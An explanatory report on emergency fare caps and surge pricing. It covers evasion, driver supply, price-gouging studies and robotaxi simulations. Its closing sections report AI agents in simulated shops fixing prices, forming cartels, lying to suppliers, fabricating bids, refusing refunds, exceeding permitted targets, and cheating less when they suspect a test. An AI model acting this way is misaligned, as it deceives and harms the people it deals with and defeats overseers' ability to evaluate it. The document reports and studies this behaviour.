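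Doyle's explanation doesn't account for the pauses, but they could have an innocent cause. Shops compete hardest during big sales, and a company might well stop raising prices when more customers are comparing them. The quoted reason includes customer traffic as well as the media. Competition doesn't explain the doubling in January 2017 as easily, though the agency chose which internal documents to quote.

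According to the law firm BCLP, the court has allowed the Nessie claim to proceed because the complaint plausibly alleges a violation, meaning the conduct would be illegal if the agency can prove it. Judge John Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, *Price Fixing*, 2026). Amazon and the agency have argued over whether that date is realistic, since Amazon also faces a trial in California (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

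A company can also make its prices harder to check by supplying poor information. The evidence for this is firmer, because the Philippine authorities fined Grab for giving its price monitor deficient data.

### Which evasions need a person?

Pricing software can get around a cap only by changing something it controls, and only if the change raises the quantity it maximises. The table applies this test to the main cases and to two others that depend on how earlier caps worked.

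| What changes | Who changes it | Evidence | Could software find it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one fare replaces the multiplier | Company | Documented, but no sign that it aimed to defeat a cap | No |
| Baseline: expensive evenings raise a ceiling based on past prices | Software or company | Possible under Uber's 60-day formula | Yes, by accident or by planning weeks ahead |
| Charge: tips before the ride | Company, perhaps with software choosing the moment | Documented in India, link to the fare ceiling unproven | The timing, but probably not the idea |
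| Charge: a higher rent by phone | Seller | One reported case | No |
| Service: drivers log off together | Drivers | Reported at one airport, discussed elsewhere | No |
| Service: cheap seats stay off sale | Software or company | Possible, and forbidden by India's 2025 order | Yes |
| Timing: price rises stop when attention is high | Company | Alleged against Amazon | Only with data on attention or complaints |

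The disappearance of cheap seats is the clearest case of a firm getting around a cap without intending to. Revenue management systems close low fare levels every day. If a government caps the highest fare and demand is strong, the software will sell every remaining seat at the cap without any new instruction.

Tip prompts can involve both human decisions and automated testing. A person has to write the prompt and allow the app to show it before a ride, but the company could then let software test when showing it produces the most completed trips. Those times would tend to be when drivers are refusing the capped fare, so the software could learn to show the prompt whenever the cap was holding the price down. It could do this without any instruction to defeat the cap or any information about it.

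People were essential to the other main cases. Drivers at Reagan airport exploited Uber's software by agreeing when to log off. If the FTC is right about Nessie, the software predicted which competitors would follow a price rise, but people at Amazon decided when to pause it. Data on prices and sales alone would not have led the algorithm to avoid press attention. A system penalized for complaints might learn to do something similar, since its penalty would be smaller if it raised prices when few customers were likely to object.

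## Does capping the price leave people without service?

A cap can do harm even when everyone obeys it, because drivers who would earn less may stay home. Many economists object to emergency price limits for this reason. *Jargon Alert*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, adds that a cap can stop firms from recovering the extra cost of supplying a disaster area and can encourage a black market. Interfluidity complained that economists defend surge pricing as dogmatically as they condemn rent control, although circumstances and policies vary widely between cities.

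The effects of a fare cap vary too. They depend mainly on how many more drivers come out when the pay goes up.

### The invented emergency under a 2.8x cap

In the invented emergency, riders make 340 − 40m requests and 40 + 5m drivers are free. Without a cap, the multiplier m climbs to 6.67 and 73 people travel. Now suppose the platform applies the 2.8x ceiling that Uber announced for New York's blizzard in January 2015:

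requests = 340 − 40 × 2.8 = 228

drivers = 40 + 5 × 2.8 = 54

Under the cap, 54 people travel and 174 requests go unanswered. The completion rate drops from 100% to 24%, but the number of rides falls by only 19, or about a quarter. Most of the people behind those 174 requests wouldn't have travelled at the uncapped price of 6.67x either. Of the 300 people who wanted a ride at the normal fare, 227 go without when there is no cap and 246 go without under the cap. Turning surge off completely, as Uber usually did after attacks, would leave 45 rides.

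How much service a cap removes depends on how many more drivers come out when the price rises. Suppose 40 + bm drivers are available when the surge multiplier is m, so each increase of one in the multiplier brings out b more drivers.

| Extra drivers per step (b) | Multiplier without a cap | Rides without a cap | Rides at 2.8x | Rides lost | Unmet requests at 2.8x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.00x | 140 | 96 | 44 | 132 |
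| 5 | 6.67x | 73 | 54 | 19 | 174 |
| 3 | 6.98x | 61 | 48 | 13 | 180 |
| 0 | 7.50x | 40 | 40 | 0 | 188 |

As drivers respond less to price, the cap prevents fewer rides but leaves more requests unmet. Unmet requests are therefore a bad measure of the cap's harm, since they are highest in the bottom row, where the cap does no harm. An airline with no spare aircraft and a robotaxi company with all its cars already on the road are both close to that row.

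Riders as a group can gain from the cap even though fewer of them travel. Nobody in this market would pay more than 8.5 times the normal fare. The 73 people who travel without a cap value their trips at 7.58 normal fares on average and pay 6.67, so together they gain about 67 normal fares. If the 54 capped rides go at random to people who request them, those riders value their trips at 5.65 on average and pay 2.8, so together they gain about 154. The cap reduces what drivers and the platform collect from 489 normal fares to 151.

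Spread over all 228 people trying to get a car, the riders' gain of 87 normal fares is about 0.38 of a fare each, or $7.60 if the normal fare is $20. If they each waste more than $7.60 worth of time refreshing the app, riders are worse off with the cap.

### Two nights in New York

The best-known evidence on what happens without surge pricing comes largely from Uber. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, compares two busy nights in New York in early 2015. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber. Nosko, then at the University of Chicago, received no payment but relied on the company's internal data.

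On the first night, 21 March, Ariana Grande played a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden. Afterwards, up to four times as many people as usual opened the app nearby, and the number of drivers there as much as doubled. Riders waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the completion rate didn't change.

Higher fares can't easily explain all the extra drivers. Fares surged for only 35 of the 75 minutes, never went above 1.8x, and averaged about 1.2x overall. Drivers could have known when the concert would end, and the prospect of steady work may have attracted them as much as the fare did. Hall and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and write that they can't make the strong claim that surge caused the increase.

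Early on New Year's Day, a technical fault stopped surge pricing across New York City from 1:24 to 1:50 a.m., and the multiplier around Madison Square Garden dropped from 2.7x to 1x. Estimated waits rose to eight minutes and the completion rate fell steeply.

Published accounts disagree about how many ride requests went unfulfilled. In the abstract on Uber's website, Hall, Kendrick and Nosko put the share at 25%. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Uber's surge pricing is good for you, Uber study says*, reported that at most 25% of rides were completed. The paper itself supports Kokalitcheva's account, because Hall and colleagues write there that a few riders got a good deal "but most were left without a ride at all", which can't be true if only a quarter of requests failed. The abstract probably mislabels the completion rate as the share of unfulfilled requests.

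Even a completion rate of 25% doesn't show how many rides the city lost. In the invented emergency, the cap produces almost the same rate, 24%, but rides fall by about a quarter. The rate also counts requests rather than people, so someone who got a car on the fourth try could count as three failures and one success.

Calculating the loss requires knowing how many drivers went home, but the fault that stopped surge also stopped Uber from recording that. Hall and colleagues say only that the number of drivers "likely dwindled". Yet their footnote on the concert cites the same night as evidence that drivers don't respond to demand when there is no surge, which the data can't show.

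The outage also differed from an emergency cap in two ways, one that would worsen a shortage of drivers and one that would ease it. It cut the fare all the way to normal, whereas a 2.8x ceiling would not have changed the 2.7x multiplier in effect a few minutes earlier. But the drivers had already gone out expecting surge fares. If Uber had announced a week ahead that it would charge normal fares all night, fewer of them would presumably have driven.

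Company authorship matters mostly because Uber had thousands of nights to choose from and outsiders couldn't check its records. But the fault happened at that time by chance, so New Year's Eve is better evidence than the concert. It is quite convincing evidence that requests far exceed the available cars when the fare drops to normal at the busiest hour of the year. We can learn little from it about how many fewer people travel, and even less about what would happen during a flood.

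### Wild goose chases

The invented market assumes that each driver can take one request no matter how scarce cars become. In practice, a shortage can make each driver less productive, which may be the most serious argument against a tight cap.

*Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2018) describes how a low price can leave people without service. When demand is high and the price is low, riders quickly take every idle car nearby. The nearest free car for the next rider may be far away, but the app sends it anyway. Drivers then spend longer getting to pickups, complete fewer trips and earn less. Some stop driving for the night, which leaves the remaining cars even further from riders.

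The waits from the two New York nights indicate roughly how large the effect is. A driver whose trips last 15 minutes could complete about 3.4 an hour with 2.6-minute pickups, but only 2.6 an hour with eight-minute pickups, which is nearly a quarter fewer. If the 54 drivers in the capped emergency lost as much time, they would provide the equivalent of 41 rides instead of 54, and the total loss compared with the uncapped market would rise from 19 rides to 32.

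A higher price prevents this by reducing requests, even if it attracts no additional drivers. A cap can therefore reduce the number of rides even when the number of drivers is fixed. The bottom row of the table leaves out this effect.

Castillo and colleagues argued in 2018 that if governments banned surge pricing, companies would probably charge high prices all the time instead. This worry is reasonable for a permanent ban but applies less to a cap that lasts a weekend, since a company is unlikely to raise its everyday fares and drive away customers because of a few days a year.

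The published version of *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025) reports that some changes to how the app matches riders with drivers also stop the chases, although surge works better. One simple change is to refuse matches beyond a certain distance, as the Philippines now does with its five-kilometre limit. Some riders then get an immediate refusal instead of a car 20 minutes away, but drivers spend more of their time carrying passengers. A regulator who caps fares in an emergency could impose such a limit at the same time. Knoepfle worked for Uber, and the finding that surge works better suits the company, but the mechanism follows from the geography of pickups, so readers don't have to trust Uber to accept it.

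### What is known about drivers and surge

Studies of how drivers respond to surge disagree partly because they measure different things. In 2015, researchers ran 43 imitation copies of Uber's app and compared times when one area had a higher multiplier than its neighbours with times when all had the same multiplier. In all six areas they examined, newly available cars made up a larger share of the total during a surge, by 3.7% on average, though some of those drivers had just dropped off a passenger there. The share of cars leaving also rose in five of the six areas. The researchers had expected drivers to flock to the surging area, and suggested that traffic or a lack of riders willing to pay might explain why they hadn't.

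Uber's data is more favourable to surge pricing. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* uses another fault, which hid the map of surge prices from some drivers in ten cities. A comparison with drivers who could still see the map suggests that it explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. Even the lower end of that range is a real effect, but it only concerns movement between areas. A driver who crosses town to a surging district helps the people there but leaves fewer cars somewhere else. That is useful after a concert, but much less so when a storm has hit the whole city.

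Surge may do more to bring out occasional drivers than full-time ones. A study of two Chinese cities by Wei Miao and colleagues, described in the UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers*, found that part-time drivers gained the most from surge and full-timers the least. Castillo likewise estimates that in Houston, drivers who work long hours lose the most from surge, especially women. A plausible reason is that part-timers can choose to drive when fares are high, while full-timers share those hours with them and also work when fares are low.

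In theory, surge pricing benefits riders. The Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber's surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) summarises a model by Gérard Cachon, Kaitlin Daniels and Ruben Lobel. In the model, a taxi system with a fixed fare either fails to meet peak demand or keeps cars idle for the rest of the day. Surge pricing allows more service at the peak and a lower ordinary fare, so riders gain overall if they would otherwise have struggled to find a taxi.

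In the 2025 version of his paper, Castillo estimates that riders gain more from surge pricing than drivers and Uber lose. The total gain is 2.15% of gross revenue, or $2.15 for every $100 that riders spend. His 2020 draft put the total gain at 1.59% and the gain to riders at 5.25%. As he revised the model, he cut the gain to riders to 3.57%. Riders still benefit, but their estimated gain fell by about a third, so the estimate needs a wide margin of error.

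Castillo compares surge with a uniform fare that Uber can set as high as it likes, every day of the year, so these numbers don't measure the loss from an emergency cap. A cap of 2.8x for one weekend would affect almost none of Houston's ordinary surges, since multipliers there rarely passed three, so it would lose very little of the $2.15. During that weekend, though, the loss per ride could be much larger than Castillo's average, because the gap between the uncapped and capped prices is widest in an emergency.

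### Price-gouging laws in the pandemic

Studies of price-gouging laws deal with goods rather than rides, but they cover real emergencies. When Covid-19 reached the United States, 34 states already had such laws, eight introduced new ones and eight had none. In *Learning to Hoard*, Chakraborti and Roberts (2021) used these differences to test whether the laws made people search harder for scarce goods.

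One study tracked Google shopping searches for hand sanitiser and toilet paper in every state from 22 January to 3 May 2020, and compared the change after a law limiting prices came into force with the change in states that had no such law. Searches for sanitiser rose about 60% more in states with long-standing laws and about 48% more in states with new ones. When each state was paired with a similar one that had no law, the estimates were 80% and about 53%. In the original comparison, they fell to about 39% and 34% after allowing for Covid cases, deaths, lockdowns and travel.

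Chakraborti and Roberts think people had learned from earlier emergencies. Someone who has seen empty shelves under a price-gouging law may stock up as soon as the next one takes effect, contributing to another shortage.

Webcams provide a check on this because they were also in great demand that spring, but the laws didn't cover them. Searches for webcams generally rose by similar amounts everywhere, which is reassuring. Among states with Republican governors, though, webcam searches rose more in states with new laws in the paired comparison, so something other than the laws probably affected searches there. Searches for sanitiser had also begun rising slightly earlier in states without laws, which makes the later increase in those states look smaller and the effect of the laws look larger.

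More searching also doesn't necessarily mean there is a shortage. People may search more because shelves are empty, because they expect them to be, or because the price is still low enough to make buying worthwhile. The study is fairly good evidence that the laws increased shopping effort, but it doesn't measure how much sanitiser people went without. The hoarding part of the argument doesn't apply to ride-hailing, because people can't stockpile rides.

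In the working paper *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*, the same economists (Chakraborti and Roberts, 2021) used smartphone location data to count how many other phones the average phone came near in shops and other commercial premises. Contacts increased when the laws came into force, presumably because people were going from shop to shop. From this they estimated that, about three to four weeks later, the laws caused 12 to 17 extra Covid deaths a day in the average state that had one.

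That estimate is hard to believe. Twelve deaths a day in each of around 40 states is nearly 500 a day, so a limit on the price of household goods would account for about a quarter of those states' Covid deaths in early April. Estimating deaths from contacts also adds the uncertainty of a second statistical model. States with laws were more densely populated and had more cases and deaths than the eight without, which include Wyoming and the Dakotas. Chakraborti and Roberts tried to correct for this by dividing their figures by population density, but that's a crude adjustment for an epidemic that hit some cities far harder than others.

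The published version, from 2023, uses county-level data. The two economists also summarised their work for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, in *How Price-Gouging Regulation Undermined COVID-19 Mitigation*. They repeat that contacts increased, and add that the increase more than offset the reduction from stay-at-home orders. They give no number of deaths and write only that the laws "may well have increased" the growth in cases. Only the finding about contacts is worth taking seriously.

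### Petrol stations after hurricanes

Petrol is closer to ride-hailing, because people often need it to evacuate and can store only a limited amount. In *Hurricanes and Gasoline Price Gouging* (2020), Beatty, Lade and Shimshack studied Florida and Louisiana during the 2004 to 2008 hurricane seasons, when 14 hurricanes came ashore near stations in their data. Their daily prices came from purchases with fleet cards, which companies give their drivers to buy fuel. The main sample covered 4,673 stations.

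The researchers found no widespread gouging. Between four and 14 days after a landfall, pump prices within 100 miles rose by 7 to 9 cents a gallon, while wholesale prices rose by about 11 cents. Stations' margins over wholesale prices were about 3 cents lower than usual. But about 4% of stations took more than 20 cents a gallon above their normal margin, so some of the drivers who complained may have been right about their own station.

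Service was affected much more than prices. On the day of landfall, the number of stations recording at least one fleet-card purchase fell by about 40%. Power cuts and empty roads explained part of this, but after allowing for local traffic, outages, weather and disaster declarations, Beatty and colleagues still found a drop of about 25%, which took six to ten days to disappear. Margins fell most at independent stations, which were also the slowest to return.

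One explanation is that some station owners stayed closed or let their fuel run out because they couldn't recover the higher wholesale price without risking public anger or an investigation by the attorney general. If so, the law caused the kind of shortage economists warn about. Beatty and colleagues consider this explanation consistent with their results but don't rule out others. A county's outage figure doesn't show whether a particular station had power, and an independent station may have waited longer for a tanker.

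The study's evidence on wholesale costs also weakens the case against the law. Stations passed on about half of a hurricane-related cost increase after six days and all of it after about 25. This was nearly as fast as for other cost increases, with a slight delay in the first ten days. Margins shrink temporarily after any jump in wholesale prices, so the law can be responsible for only a small part of the drop. Both states' laws also let sellers pass on higher costs. Because both states had a law throughout, the study has no uncapped market for comparison.

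Wright, Placid and Allen (2020), in *Price Gouging In A Hurricane*, reached a different conclusion about Hurricane Irma in 2017. They found that petrol prices in Florida and Georgia had risen and levelled off well before the emergency declarations that triggered the laws, and judged the laws inconsequential. If they are right, the laws did little to protect drivers or reduce the supply of petrol. A cap can cause a shortage only if it holds the price down, and a law that takes effect late and allows for higher costs may seldom do that.

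### Closed roads and dangerous streets

The case against caps is weakest in the first hour after an attack. Police close streets, traffic stops, and a driver at home across the city can't reach the scene in time at any fare. Only drivers already nearby can help. This puts the market near the bottom of the table, and a cap prevents few rides as long as the app doesn't send cars on long pickups.

After a storm, drivers have time to respond to higher pay. Uber's figures from Hurricane Sandy, when three times as many cars followed a doubling of pay, suggest that a cap on drivers' earnings could greatly reduce the number of rides on the second or third day. Boston riders waited nine extra minutes during Massachusetts's long pandemic ban, also according to Uber, which suggests that long limits reduce service. Even a cap that does almost no harm in its first hour may do considerable harm if officials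 forget to remove it.

Having fewer drivers isn't always a loss, either. A flooded underpass or a street with a gunman in it is dangerous for the driver as well as the passenger. A surge map shows only that cars are scarce, so drivers may not know about the danger. This weakens the argument defenders of surge can make, that drivers are free to judge the risk and deserve to be paid for taking it. If the map influences even a tenth of drivers' decisions about where to go, an uncapped surge around an attack will draw some of them towards it with no warning. A company that wants cars there should tell drivers what has happened and let them choose.

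### Who gets the rides that remain?

A cap also changes who travels. Suppose 30 people in the invented market are stranded and can afford at most three times the normal fare. Without a cap, none of them travels. With a 2.8x cap, they can all request a ride, but only 24% of requests succeed, so about seven get home.

At best, the cap gives a stranded person the same chance of getting a ride as someone on the way to a party, which is better than no chance but still poor. Shortages are hard on poorer people too, even when prices are capped. Chakraborti and Roberts found that price-gouging laws increased contact between people in shops among all income groups, but significantly less among the richest quarter, who could more easily order online or pay for delivery.

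### Paying drivers more than riders pay

A platform could avoid losing drivers by capping only what riders pay, as Uber briefly did after Sandy. In the invented emergency, riders would pay 2.8 times the normal fare and drivers would receive 6.67 times. All 73 rides would go ahead, but someone would have to cover the difference, 3.87 normal fares per ride or about 284 in total. At a normal fare of $20, that is roughly $5,700 for one zone and one short period.

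The subsidy buys only 19 more rides than the cap alone, at nearly $300 each, because the 54 drivers who would have come out for 2.8x also get the higher rate. Where drivers respond more strongly, as in the top row of the table, each extra ride costs $140. The subsidy is therefore better value on the days after a storm than in the hour after an attack. It also leaves 155 requests unanswered in the invented emergency, and a city might serve those people better by spending the money on buses.

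Paying the higher rate only to the 19 additional drivers would cut the bill to about $1,500, but they are hard to identify. A bonus for drivers who weren't already working would give those who were a reason to log off and come back, as drivers at Reagan National Airport reportedly did to push up the fare.

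## What do simulations of a learning price-setter show, and what carries over to AI agents?

A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it has no drivers who might stay home when fares fall. This makes a robotaxi fleet well suited to studying how pricing software itself responds to a limit. Researchers have done this in simulation, using software that learns what prices to set. Others have let AI agents run simulated shops, where price is one of many things the agents control.

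### Hard ceilings and penalties

A hard ceiling makes some prices impossible, so the software maximises its profit R(p) subject to p ≤ c, where p is the price and c the limit. A penalty leaves every price available but makes some of them costly. The software's problem then becomes

maximise R(p) − φ × n × max(p − c, 0),

where n is the number of people who see the price and φ is the fine for each of them per unit of excess. The fine is zero up to c and grows steadily above it.

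Uber's 2.8x cap in New York was a hard ceiling, assuming the app could not quote more. Price laws mostly work by penalizing violations, so a California landlord can still advertise a 40% increase and risk a fine. A company can turn such a law into a hard ceiling by building it into its software, as Airbnb did when it blocked hosts near the Los Angeles fires from raising prices by more than 10%.

In the invented emergency, 300 people want a ride and the normal fare is, say, $20. Suppose the limit is 2.8x and the software maximises total fares minus fines. The regulator fines the company φ dollars for each 1x above the limit, multiplied by the number of people who see the higher price. At 2.8x, the company collects about $3,020 and pays no fines. At 6.67x, it collects about $9,780 and pays 300 × 3.87 × φ in fines. The two prices earn the same after fines when φ is about $5.80.

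With a fine of $5, the software therefore charges 6.67x, the same as with no rule, and the company pays about $5,800. With a fine of $6, it charges 2.8x. No fine produces a price in between, because each step up in the multiplier brings in more money than the step before, while the fine per step stays the same. If the regulator fined only completed rides, it would need a fine of about $24 to bring the price down to 2.8x, since only 73 people travel at 6.67x.

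To set a penalty, a regulator needs a rough idea of how much the company would gain by breaking the limit, which is hardest to know in an emergency. A hard ceiling works without that knowledge. But a penalty does less damage when the limit is too low, because the company can still exceed the limit if the extra rides are worth the fine.

### A robotaxi operator in Manhattan

*Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties* (Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 850 robotaxis in southern Manhattan. The simulation takes demand, fares and journey times from the city's taxi records for the afternoon and evening of Friday 20 September 2013, then adds 20% to demand to represent people who might switch from public transport.

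Every three minutes, the company's software sets a price level for each of 12 districts and decides where to send empty cars. Travellers compare the robotaxi with public transport on time and cost. Anyone who has waited more than six minutes for a car takes public transport instead. The software learned by reinforcement learning, trying different prices and car movements over 20,000 simulated sessions and coming to favour those that earned more.

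The simulation has both a hard ceiling and a fine. No fare can exceed twice the historical fare for the trip. A regulator can also fine the company for every offer above 1.2 times the historical fare, even if the traveller declines it. The software maximises fares minus running costs and fines. A "$10" fine means $10 multiplied by the excess over 1.2, so an offer at 1.3 times the historical fare costs the company $1.

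| Fine per unit of excess | $0 | $1 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers offered more than 1.2x | 22% | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| Average price level | 1.09x | 1.06x | 1.02x | 1.02x |
| Fines paid | $0 | $230 | $170 | $28 |
| Company's profit after fines | $129,500 | $128,700 | $127,000 | $126,500 |
| Trips served | 16,157 | 16,374 | 16,652 | 16,609 |
| Requests lost to waiting | 309 | 379 | 601 | 667 |

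The highest fine almost eliminated surge prices and cost the company 2.3% of its profit. Nearly all of that loss came from lower fares rather than fines. Such a small fine could work because the company had little to gain from surges, since its offers above the threshold averaged only 1.27x without a fine. An emergency that pushed fares up to the 2x ceiling would be a much harder test.

Trips increased, whereas a cap in the invented market always reduced them or left them unchanged. No drivers went home, and most cars were idle between 3 and 6 p.m., so lower fares filled cars that would have stood empty. After 7 p.m. the cars were about 97% busy with or without the fine, so lower fares attracted more people than the company could carry. This helps explain why requests lost to waiting more than doubled.

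Travellers were better off on average. Kügler and colleagues put the total gain at up to $6,700, or about 30 cents per traveller, counting fares and the value of people's time. But travellers in several districts were worse off at peak hours, often where they were already badly off. Without the fine, 60% to 75% of travellers in four districts saw surge prices in the last hour. Those prices had been rationing the cars, and without them people waited longer or gave up.

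A further comparison casts some doubt on the results for the smaller fines. The researchers took software trained without a fine and charged it the fines without retraining it. At $1 and $5, it earned slightly more than software trained with the fine ($127,600 against $127,000 at $5). Training with the fine raised profit only at $10, from $125,900 to $126,500. Software that maximised profit perfectly would have earned at least as much as the version that wasn't retrained, whatever the fine. Kügler and colleagues suspect that large fines during early trial and error taught the software to price too cautiously, and they warn that its responses may partly reflect training artefacts. Prices also fell in places that had never had a surge, which fits that explanation. The profit gaps are smaller than the usual spread between test runs, so they don't prove it, but the drops to 17% and 6% may overstate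 the effect of small fines.

In the same comparison, the software that had never faced a fine apparently kept charging the same prices at the $10 level and incurred the fine. Based on its surge offers without a fine, it would have owed about $3,500, and its profit fell by about $3,600. A fine changes the prices of software already in use only if the software keeps learning or someone at the company steps in, whereas a hard ceiling changes the next fare without either.

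### Counting the people who never asked for a ride

In a separate experiment, Kügler and colleagues fined the company for neglecting districts instead of for surge pricing. The target was to carry at least 60% of all travellers in each district, including those who chose public transport. If the target had covered only people who requested a robotaxi, the company could have met it by raising prices until few people requested one.

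The completion rate has the same flaw. In the invented emergency, the 2.8x cap cuts that rate from 100% to 24%, but the share of all 300 would-be riders who get a ride falls only from 24% to 18%.

Kügler and colleagues also trained a second program to act as the regulator, adjusting the fines for neglect in each district every hour. On a score that weighed missed targets against the size of the fines, it did up to 15.6% better than a fixed fine of the same average size. Its strictest version cut the share of districts below the target from 26% to 16%, the same as a fixed fine at the maximum level. Most of the remaining shortfall was in the evening, when the company had no spare cars, and the regulating program learned to lower the fines then because they had so little effect.

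These experiments simulate one ordinary evening with a single company, and everyone can take a bus or subway instead. They are good evidence of how a fine affects learning software, but we can't infer much from them about what would happen in a flood that had closed the subway.

### AI agents in charge of a shop

The robotaxi software controls only prices and the positions of empty cars. An agent built on a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, can also write emails, negotiate and decide how to treat customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. Its instructions, reproduced in *Vending-Bench 2*, tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

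The first version of the test mainly measured whether a model could keep track of the business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model failed in some runs, for instance because it forgot its orders. By September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, ended the year with an average of $15,515, and it had become more interesting to ask how the models made their money.

Some of the agents' behavior resembles surge pricing. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location. When ChatGPT's machine sold out of Kit Kats, Claude immediately raised its own Kit Kat prices by 75%. Other tactics needed language. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of GPT-5.6 Sol persuading its rivals to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cutting its own price to $2.14.

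The agents sometimes broke limits they had stated themselves. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, rather than how much harm it did. Another possibility is that its training covered fraud more thoroughly than price-fixing.

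### Do written rules hold?

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a written rule against collusion directly. In its simulation, pairs of AI-run firms decide how much of several products to make, and can earn more by quietly dividing the market between them. The study compared firms with no rule, firms instructed not to collude, and firms under a system that monitored market results and applied published sanctions. Each condition had 90 runs.

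With no rule, half the runs ended in severe collusion. The written prohibition did not reliably improve this. Under the sanctions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, or about five. The system penalized firms without rewriting their decisions, which researchers in this field call enforcement, as opposed to regimentation, which works as a hard ceiling. The system also had complete information about the market, which real regulators rarely have.

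Results from newer models suggest that training can get AI agents to follow some limits. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against other agents, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test did not involve prices, but it is evidence that AI agents don't always ignore limits that get in their way.

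Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. In one run it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 had also fabricated supplier bids. It is therefore more likely that training removed the collusion and left the lying in place than that the model lied because it had given up collusion.

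Behaving well may reduce an agent's profits. Opus 5.5 made $9,235 on average, compared with $11,182 for Opus 5, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) likewise found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and earned less. But GPT-6 Astra, which earned the most, never lied in Andon Labs' tests, so high profits don't require dishonesty.

An agent's prices also depend on details of its setup that a written rule may not mention. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents compete to sell identical products, which normally drives prices down to cost. Agents that saw all past prices, including their rival's, and set a price each round could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and assigned probabilities to a range of prices moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues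 conclude that auditors have to examine how a company has set up the agent, as well as the model and its instructions.

Small differences in set-up can raise or lower prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents coordinated more stably on high prices after their instructions were repeatedly rewritten to raise profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that high prices were harder to sustain when one agent was less patient than the other, because the less patient agent had more to gain from undercutting.

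Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. Agents have run some real shops, but on a small scale. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000.

### What the agent knows about its overseer

A surge algorithm doesn't account for how its regulator will act, though people at the company do. An inspector could therefore run a copy of the algorithm on the numbers of riders and drivers in a storm and expect to see the fare it would really charge.

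A test of an AI agent is less reliable, because the agent may recognise it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

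Anthropic also found that awareness of a test appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 (discussed in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The figure doesn't show whether those choices were better or worse as a result.

Suspecting that it is being tested can also make an agent worse at its job. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the vending-machine test that it was being tested. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Its good behaviour and its cautious business decisions in a test may both be poor guides to how it would price water in a hurricane.

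The ability to understand an overseer is also useful. The robotaxi software had to train with a fine before it could respond to one, but a single sentence immediately changed what Fable 5.2 did. A company could tell a shop agent not to raise prices by more than 10%, and the agent might comply immediately. Because the written ban on collusion failed, the company would be wise to also program the till to reject any price above that limit.

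### One number or many kinds of action

A surge algorithm's main output is a single number that every rider can see. Regulators can cap it, riders can post it online, and one check in the app can enforce the limit. Hard caps also work on an AI agent's actions when those actions pass through software the agent doesn't control. For example, a vending machine can refuse a price above $3, and a bank can refuse a payment above $500.

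Honesty has no such threshold. No simple check could have stopped the email in which Opus 5.5 gave a supplier false prices, because the email looked like ordinary negotiation. A penalty could apply to lies, but only if somebody detected them. Andon Labs could detect them because it had the model's reasoning and the true prices to compare with the email, while the supplier had only the email.

A capped company can pursue revenue in other ways, and this problem is more serious with AI agents. An agent that can write messages and negotiate could, without a person's help, ask for a tip before the ride or quote a higher rent by phone. If its instructions reward only the bank balance, capping its prices doesn't reduce its incentive to save money on refunds.

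The robotaxi experiment's way of measuring service would help here. If a company judges its shop agent by the share of refund requests it grants, the agent could raise that share by making refunds hard to request, just as a robotaxi operator could raise its completion rate by pricing people out. Measuring refunds as a share of all faulty items sold would prevent this, but the count of faulty items would have to come from the machine's own records, because the agent could leave faulty sales out of its reports.
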